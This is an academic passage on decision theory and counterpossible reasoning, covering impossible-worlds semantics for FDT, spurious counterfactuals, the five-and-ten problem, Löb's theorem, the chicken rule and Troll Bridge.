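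### Complete worlds and their contradictions

Brogaard and Salerno's worlds are complete, meaning that each contains every sentence or its negation, and sometimes both. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, argues that complete but inconsistent worlds give wrong verdicts. His main example concerns intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" for every A. Assume that classical logic is correct, and consider this conditional:

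If intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, then A would be true and so would B.

This is true because intuitionistic logic treats "and" in the usual way. Bjerring holds that the worlds relevant to it are logically inconsistent. He then proves that every complete, inconsistent world contains at least one of the following: a sentence and its negation, a conjunction and the negation of one of its parts, or two sentences and the negation of their conjunction.

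Suppose the closest world contains both C and not-C. Then "if intuitionistic logic were correct and 'A and B' were true, C and not-C would both be true" is true. It should be false, since intuitionistic logic does not allow contradictions either. We could avoid this by letting several worlds tie for closest, each with a different contradiction, so that no particular contradiction holds at all of them. But then "C and not-C would not both be true" is also false under the same antecedent, because one of the tied worlds contains both. The other two flaws cause the same problem.

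Bjerring restricts the argument to suppositions about logic and allows that it may not apply to some mathematical ones, which may include "δ returns 'defect'". But a complete world where δ returns "defect" must still specify every step of δ's run, including where it departs from the real one. If several such worlds tie for closest, there need be no particular step that would have gone differently. This is harmless when the opponent is an exact copy of δ, but if the opponent's program shares only some of δ's steps, it matters a great deal where the departure occurs.

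One way to avoid Bjerring's argument is to allow incomplete worlds, as Nolan does, where some sentences are neither true nor false. Bjerring worries that if any set of sentences counts as a world, the worlds explain very little. For any two different sentences, some world would contain the first without the second, so the worlds themselves couldn't explain a connection between the two.

He prefers worlds that obey some non-classical logic, and groups them by that logic. If an antecedent presupposes that a certain logic is correct, the worlds that obey that logic are closest, so whatever follows from the antecedent in that logic is true under the supposition. At the intuitionistic worlds, if "A and B" is true, then A and B are each true, and the only world with a contradiction is the one where everything is true, which is very far away.

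The repair works because a rival logic comes with its own rules, so someone who supposes that intuitionistic logic is correct can look up what follows. The supposition that δ returns "defect" presupposes no particular logic and comes with no rival arithmetic in which δ's program returns "defect". A defender of FDT would have to supply such an arithmetic from many candidates.

### One false sum, many changes

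The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes this vivid with the sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use for their two calculators. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The post lists five ways to understand this:

- Nothing else changes. Subtracting 1048 and then 6288 from both sides shows that 0 is not 0, and in the end no number equals itself.
- Addition has a single exception, for this pair of numbers. Then 1 + 6288 + 1047 can still be 7336, so it matters how we group the numbers.
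- The plus sign stands for another operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" refers to some other number, so the usual system of writing numbers breaks down.
- Numerals to the right of an equals sign are in base 16. The correct answer is then "1CA8", and no fact about numbers has changed.

These changes have different effects on other calculations. A third calculator might be working out 6289 + 1047, which also equals 7336. Its display would stay the same if addition had one exception but change if the plus sign meant subtraction.

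The same choice arises for δ. If the opponent is an exact copy, any change to the function affects both players. But the opponent might run a different program that reaches the same answers by another route, as the third calculator does. If δ merely gets an exception for this one situation, the opponent still cooperates and the agent gets 3 by defecting. If the change is to a principle that both programs rely on, the opponent defects too and the agent gets 1. Real predictors are more like this opponent than like an exact copy.

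Brogaard and Salerno answer Williamson's argument about 5 + 7 by describing a world where 5 + 7 is 13 but someone who answered 11 still gave 0 right answers, not 1. But if a world can leave out consequences in this way, there can also be a world where δ returns "defect" and the copy, running δ, cooperates. FDT needs worlds where δ's output still determines the copy's action and the agent's payoff, but where the consequences stop before they reach 0 = 1.

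*Contaminated Worlds Theory* also tentatively proposes a way to use the explosion. If an agent could identify and discard the worlds where everything is provable, only the action her theory actually recommends would remain. This would tell her what δ returns, but not whether that action is a good choice. For a program that always defects, the remaining action would be "defect", since that is what the program returns.

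### Holding one's own algorithm fixed

Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility condition, which puts every possible world closer than any impossible one, makes matters worse for an agent who is certain that she runs δ. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness, the assumption that she would still be running δ whatever her algorithm returned, violates this condition.

In the counterfactual "if my algorithm returned 'defect', it would still be δ", Counterfactual Robustness gives "it would still be δ" a probability of 1, while Nolan's condition gives it 0. Read de dicto, the antecedent is possible, since the agent could have run another program, so only possible worlds count under Nolan's condition. δ returns "cooperate" in all possible worlds, so in any of them where the agent's algorithm returns "defect", that algorithm is not δ.

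In the copy example, Nolan's condition therefore selects worlds where the agent runs another program. If the copy still runs δ there, as the player on the other planet did, it cooperates and the agent gets 3 by defecting.

A defender of FDT could give up Nolan's condition, but she would then need another way to protect ordinary reasoning from impossible worlds. She could instead suppose only that δ returns "defect", without mentioning "my algorithm". That antecedent is impossible, so Nolan's condition does not exclude the worlds she needs. But "if δ returned 'defect'" and "if my algorithm returned 'defect'" can then have different consequences, even for an agent who is certain that her algorithm is δ. Huang and Wen's weaker condition would permit some worlds where the agent runs δ and δ returns "defect", but it would not make them the closest.

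### Expected utility under an impossible supposition

So far the agent has asked only which conditionals are true. To calculate an expected utility, she also needs probabilities under the supposition, and Schwarz doubts that she can have coherent ones. While supposing that δ returns "defect", she should presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because "all bets are off", he says, if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1. But those axioms, together with δ's program, entail that δ returns "cooperate", and an ordinary probability function gives probability 1 to anything that follows from certainties. So she should be certain both that δ returns "cooperate" and, by supposition, that it returns "defect".

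In the copy example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would then each have probability 1. The weighted sum for defecting would be 2 + 1 = 3, more than the payoff of either outcome. If she does not draw the conclusion about "cooperate", her sum is sensible, but her probabilities break the usual rules. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT falls under a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that agents whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

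Kocurek replies that the objection conflates two meanings of words such as "not" and "and". When theorists state the laws of probability, "not A" holds at a world exactly when A does not hold there. An agent may use "not A" differently, so that her sentences "A" and "not A" both hold at some impossible worlds. If we suppose "A and not A" in the agent's sense, both of her sentences have probability 1. But the laws still hold in the theorist's sense, in which "A and not A" has probability 0 and the probability of "not A" is 1 minus that of A.

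This seems right for probability. The mathematics allows a total probability of 1 to be spread over a set of worlds that includes impossible ones. Expected utility also requires each world to have a single payoff. A world where the agent gets a payoff of 1 and also a payoff of 2 can have a probability, but it has no definite value. Since the probability laws don't rule out such worlds, the agent must exclude them separately.

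Schwarz also asks whether δ's outputs in other problems would stay the same if it returned something different in this one. Suppose the agent plays two games against copies and one against a simple program that always cooperates. She does best by cooperating with the copies and defecting against the simple program, which yields 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. But if she supposes that δ's outputs all change together, she compares defecting everywhere, which yields 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, with cooperating everywhere, which yields 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. So she cooperates with the simple program too, and gets 6 instead of 7. As Schwarz puts it, FDT would be recommending one act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

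Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want outputs to change together, so FDT can't hold every other output fixed either. Their agent Fiona dislikes exercise but wants to be fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym. She goes today because she assumes that if she skips today, she will skip next week too. The two decisions have different inputs, because the date and her memories will have changed. So FDT has to treat some differences between inputs as relevant and others as irrelevant, and neither the truth rule nor the laws of probability determine which are relevant.

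### Shifting the interpretation

Kocurek, building on work with the philosopher Ethan Jerzak, proposes that to suppose something impossible is to consider a different interpretation of the words that express it. The agent looks for pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the antecedent true, then checks whether they also make the consequent true. For a simple language of counterfactuals, this yields the same logic as impossible worlds, but the two approaches differ in richer languages. The proposal also suggests how people can know counterpossibles, since they can reason about what sentences would mean under other conventions.

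In the copy example, the agent might let "δ" stand for a function just like the real one except that it returns "defect" in this game. She must then choose a world to go with it. If she keeps the actual world, both players still run the old function, so they both cooperate and she gets 2, even though "δ returns 'defect'" is now true. To get the answer FDT needs, she must pair the new interpretation with a world where both players run the new function. If only her program changes, she gets 3.

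Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory. Of the vastly many interpretations, people consider only a few reasonable ones, and which are reasonable depends on context. He concedes that in a sense the problem "lingers". His account removes one source of mystery, because no world in it is impossible. But it still leaves the choice between 1, 2 and 3, which is now a choice of pairs instead of worlds.

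### Where the dependency graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the choice by giving the agent a finished graph of what depends on what. They require that when she imagines a different output, she changes "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on it, but they set aside how she does this. They also leave open how to discover such graphs, and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

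Soares and Fallenstein had already described two obstacles. The first is that the agent must find the algorithms in a world made of physical parts, which involves more than spotting exact copies. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs one arrow to the opponent's action from δ and another from a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. Without the arrow from δ, defecting would have the higher calculated value.

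The other obstacle is working out how a change to one algorithm affects the rest. A program that refers to δ clearly depends on it. It is less clear whether a program depends on δ if it merely correlates with δ or relies on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are violated when an algorithm returns something other than what it returns, and are not sure the question is meaningful.

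Experiments help us work out causal graphs. We can flip a switch to find out whether it controls a lamp. But nobody can make δ return "defect" on an input for which it returns "cooperate". An agent can still observe δ and another system on many inputs and become confident that they compute the same function. That would support an arrow from δ to an exact copy, given the principle that systems computing a function would change with it. She would not learn how a near copy would behave if δ's output were different, because her evidence concerns what the two programs actually return.

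The semantics of impossible worlds does not supply the missing arrows, because it fits a graph with or without them and does not explain why one graph is correct. Given a graph, we can define an ordering to match, on which the closest worlds are those where δ's output and everything downstream of it change and the rest stays the same. If the graph has an arrow from δ to the copy, "If δ returned 'defect', I would get 1" is true. But someone who leaves out that arrow can define an ordering in the same way, and on that ordering "If δ returned 'defect', I would get 3" is true.

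An FDT agent may not need an explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenarios she imagines as tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, rather than worlds that exist independently of her. Kocurek suggests that there may be no single ordering or graph that works for every case. Artificial agents might instead learn by trial and error which ones earn the most utility in typical situations, though he adds that an account of how agents should assess these probabilities would be more satisfactory.

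In the copy example, the result of such learning depends on whether the trainer changes both players together or only one. If she changes both, a pair who use FDT's graph earn 2 each and a pair who use the graph without the arrow earn 1 each, so learning favors FDT's graph. If she changes one player and leaves the other cooperating, a player who uses the graph without the arrow earns 3, so learning favors that graph. The trainer has already decided whether the copy's action depends on the agent's when she chooses which players to change together.

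## Spurious counterfactuals: when an agent proves the wrong conditional

An agent might not need a graph if it could prove what follows from each of its possible outputs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that tries to do this. It is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that also evaluates the outputs of the agent's algorithm. The procedure starts with a description of the agent's program and of an environment that contains the agent. It takes the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome o and action a, asks whether Peano arithmetic proves a sentence of this form:

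If the agent's program outputs a, the outcome is o.

The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action it finds that provably yields the outcome being considered. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the best outcome is 3. There is no proof that either action yields 3, because the copy always does the same as the agent. The next outcome is 2, and arithmetic proves that cooperating yields it, so the procedure returns "cooperate". The proof works out the connection between the agent and the copy from the description of the environment, so nobody has to draw an arrow from δ to the copy. The procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, because no ordinary program can always do this. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best action rather than write software.

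The sentence is a material conditional. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose the procedure evaluates a program that always outputs Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it selects Med as the best action, although Med is worth only 2.

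A spurious counterfactual is a provable material conditional about an action the agent does not take. The conditional is true only because the agent does not take the action, but the agent treats it as describing what the action would bring about.

The fault does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the procedure would not take some action a. Arithmetic would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure tries that outcome first, so it would return either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the procedure cannot return a, so it returns the other action and gets the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome, or there is no action that arithmetic proves it won't take, and none of its conditionals is spurious.

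### The five-and-ten problem

Other agents do reason wrongly about themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. Its program spends a long time looking for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since the $10 bill is worth more.

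It succeeds because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic proves P. Arithmetic therefore proves that conditional only when it can prove P anyway, not for every P as we might expect.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and add not-P as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that arithmetic does not prove P, which means that adding not-P causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Adding not-P leads to a contradiction only if arithmetic already proves P, so arithmetic proves P.

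Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, as a material conditional with a false antecedent.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the agent and its environment, so arithmetic can prove the conclusion in step 4.
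6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, so it will not find a mistake by thinking further. It will not find one through experience either, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

Checking proofs for validity doesn't prevent the problem either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and, if the proof is valid, takes the action it shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a proof that is both valid and spurious.

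Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the $5 when its search succeeds and the $10 when it fails. The agent could instead look for any proof that compares the two payoffs, and take whichever bill the first such proof ranks higher. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is short. But spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the environment with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that doesn't involve analysing the program.

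*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how much depends on the order of the search. Its agent, which has an oracle, goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a set order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it starts with $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill. If it could prove it would not take the $10, it would record $0 for that bill and take the $5. So if "I do not take the $10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

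Suppose instead that the agent starts with $10 for both bills. If it found a proof that it would not take the $10, it would record $10 for that bill and take it. Sound arithmetic therefore contains no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this design are guaranteed the best result, whatever the actual payoffs, if and only if they start with the best possible payoff for every action. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also tries the best outcome first, which explains why it is safe when it evaluates itself.

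### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule with the same effect, called the chicken rule after the game of chicken that the agent seems to play with the universe. Before the agent considers payoffs, it checks whether arithmetic proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Doing so would make a proved sentence false, so if arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists and the rule is never triggered. There is therefore no proof that the agent will not take the $10, and no spurious conditional that depends on one.

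Benson-Tilsen is not wholly satisfied with this rule, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its program. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. Under the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

A real agent may never be certain what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined but doesn't make them sensible. For example, a robot might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to end terribly, because a damaged robot would do many other foolish things. If it always goes left for that reason, it is reasoning badly.

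The robot could instead try each path at random now and then, in a way it can't predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but it shows only what happens when an action is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, but would reject an applicant who was consistently willing to steal.

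### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a further problem, which Demski presents in the post *Troll Bridge* and credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay off it, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and its design avoids the usual spurious proofs.

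1. Suppose arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose that I cross.
2. Staying off the bridge provably yields 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for something that I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true.
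6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and I should not cross.

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so its refusal to cross the bridge is understandable. Demski objects to its reason for refusing, because the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would hold. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

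In a version with probabilities, the decision itself is wrong. The agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, as the chicken rule requires, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident that it would cross for some other reason. If it weighed the risk, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Instead, it concludes from a similar proof that crossing is worth exactly −10. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit. An agent that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

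A reader of *Troll Bridge* commented that the agent's reasoning can sound sane, because to cross, it would have to prove itself consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replies that a chess player should not reject a move because anyone who made it would have to be mad and would play the rest of the game badly. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it mad. This seems right, but it doesn't give the agent a way to separate an action's consequences from what the action would reveal about the agent. Simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common.

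### What impossible worlds add

A truth rule that includes impossible worlds shows what goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem. "If I took the $10, I would get $0" is true only if the agent gets $0 at the closest worlds where it takes the $10. The payoff rule is unchanged at those worlds, so the agent gets $10 and the counterfactual is false. The material conditional is true only because the agent actually takes the $5, so proving it does not establish the counterfactual.

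*Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) argues that some of the counterpossibles computability theorists use are true and others are false. If this is right, these theorists already distinguish true counterfactuals from provable material conditionals, since the antecedents are provably false and every one of these claims is therefore provable as a material conditional.

A vacuist cannot give this diagnosis directly, because the agent's program provably takes the $5, which on her view makes "if this program took the $10, I would get $0" true. She can still point to possible worlds where the agent runs a different program, takes the $10 and gets $10. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could likewise search for proofs about other programs, since the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. He considers only proofs about the agent's own program because he wants to understand agents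 that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Supposing a different program is not enough for those agents, or for the two species that arrived independently at the same decision theory.

The diagnosis of Troll Bridge is less clear. If the closest worlds where the agent crosses keep its program and the rules for running it, arithmetic is inconsistent there and the bridge blows up. If those worlds instead keep arithmetic consistent, the program does something its code does not allow, and the agent crosses safely. Demski's objection supports choosing the second kind of world, but the truth rule allows either.

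An agent also needs a way to find out which counterfactuals are true. Classical logic lets it draw too many conclusions from an impossible supposition, but a logic designed for impossible worlds lets it draw too few. Huang and Wen's axioms guarantee classical reasoning only under logically possible suppositions. When a supposition is logically impossible, they guarantee little more than that the supposition itself would be true.

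Suppose the agent imagines that its program, exactly as written and run by the usual rules, returns "$10". It may accept that it would then take the $10, and that if it took the $10 it would get $10. It still cannot infer that it would get $10. Huang and Wen prove that a mechanical method can determine which formulas are valid in their system, but that does not help here, because each of their models already specifies which worlds are closest.

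### Changing the logic

Another option is to let the agent reason in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. An agent that knows it will take the $5 could then suppose that it takes the $10 without every conclusion following.

Using a paraconsistent logic is not enough by itself to block the five-and-ten argument. The faulty step goes from "I do not take the $10" to "if I take the $10, I get $0", without using a contradiction. A paraconsistent logic cannot keep both this step and modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B", because together they would let us derive any B from A and not-A. But some paraconsistent logics keep the step and drop modus ponens. An agent using one of these could still prove the spurious conditional once it had proved that it would not take the $10. The agent needs a logic that rejects the step itself, such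 as a relevant logic, in which the antecedent of a conditional must have some bearing on the consequent. Even rejecting the step might not block the Troll Bridge argument, which never goes from a false antecedent to an arbitrary consequent.

We also need a reason to choose one such logic over another. If we choose it because it yields the conditionals we already accept, it cannot justify them. We would want an account of what the conditionals mean, and impossible worlds are one candidate. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski 2025) instead treats rules of inference as basic and does without models, for counterfactuals in general. To apply this approach to FDT, someone would still have to find rules that let the agent infer an empty box from "δ returns two-boxing" without also allowing inferences it doesn't need.

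### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Some critics avoid impossible suppositions by adopting counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this view, the agent is only uncertain what it will do. It can use material conditionals while it remains uncertain, and searching for proofs is a reasonable way to choose. But an agent that becomes sure of its action too early is still vulnerable to spurious conditionals, so it probably needs the chicken rule and then faces Troll Bridge. Nonrealism also makes it hard to criticise anyone's choice, because an observer who has worked out what the agent will do can prove every material conditional about its other options.

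A second alternative, policy-dependent source code, treats the agent's program as depending on its policy (what it would do in each situation). On this view, if I had taken the $10, I would have been running a different program. This is close to the de dicto reading of "my algorithm". A proof that program A takes the $5 then doesn't contradict the supposition that I take the $10, because under that supposition I am not running A. Since the agent has no contradiction to reason from, it doesn't need the chicken rule.

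But a consistent world can still be the wrong one to consider. Suppose an agent has faced the same two paths many times and has always received 10 for going left. A world in which it now goes right might be one where its history was a rare accident and going right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that its own world does not offer. Defenders reply that it is at least as strange to imagine a program built to choose the best option choosing one that is obviously worse. Imagining a program identical to A except in this choice would avoid the strange rewards, but an independent system that computes A's original function would not share the exception, so the agent would again defect against the player on the other planet.

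Pragmatic FDT keeps the link to other systems but restricts what the agent may infer from it. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth. It then looks for processes that probably match its own decision process, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, perhaps after relabelling. For each match, it finds the policy that would be best if choosing it also fixed what the other process does. The agent weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by doing so.

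Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the other player would defect without a match. CDT recommends defecting, for a payoff of 1. If the agent is 90 per cent confident of a match, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, so it cooperates. It would do so at any confidence above 50 per cent. In the five-and-ten problem there is nothing to match, so the agent follows CDT and takes the $10. It never tries to derive its own action from its source code, so it never reaches the contradiction that would let it prove anything.

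The restriction has a drawback, described in the proposal itself. Suppose a predictor rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option instead of its best. If the agent counts the reward in favour of the second-best option, that option may become the best and no longer earn the reward. The agent can consider different outputs, but not different ways of selecting among them. Any agent that always takes its top-ranked option has this problem, so the problem is not a strong reason to prefer another version of FDT.

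The matches are a more serious limitation. The agent can find them by comparing code, testing two systems on many inputs, or running randomised trials of a predictor's record. These are sensible ways to find out whether two systems agree, but like the observations that support an arrow in FDT's graph, they do not show what a near copy would do.
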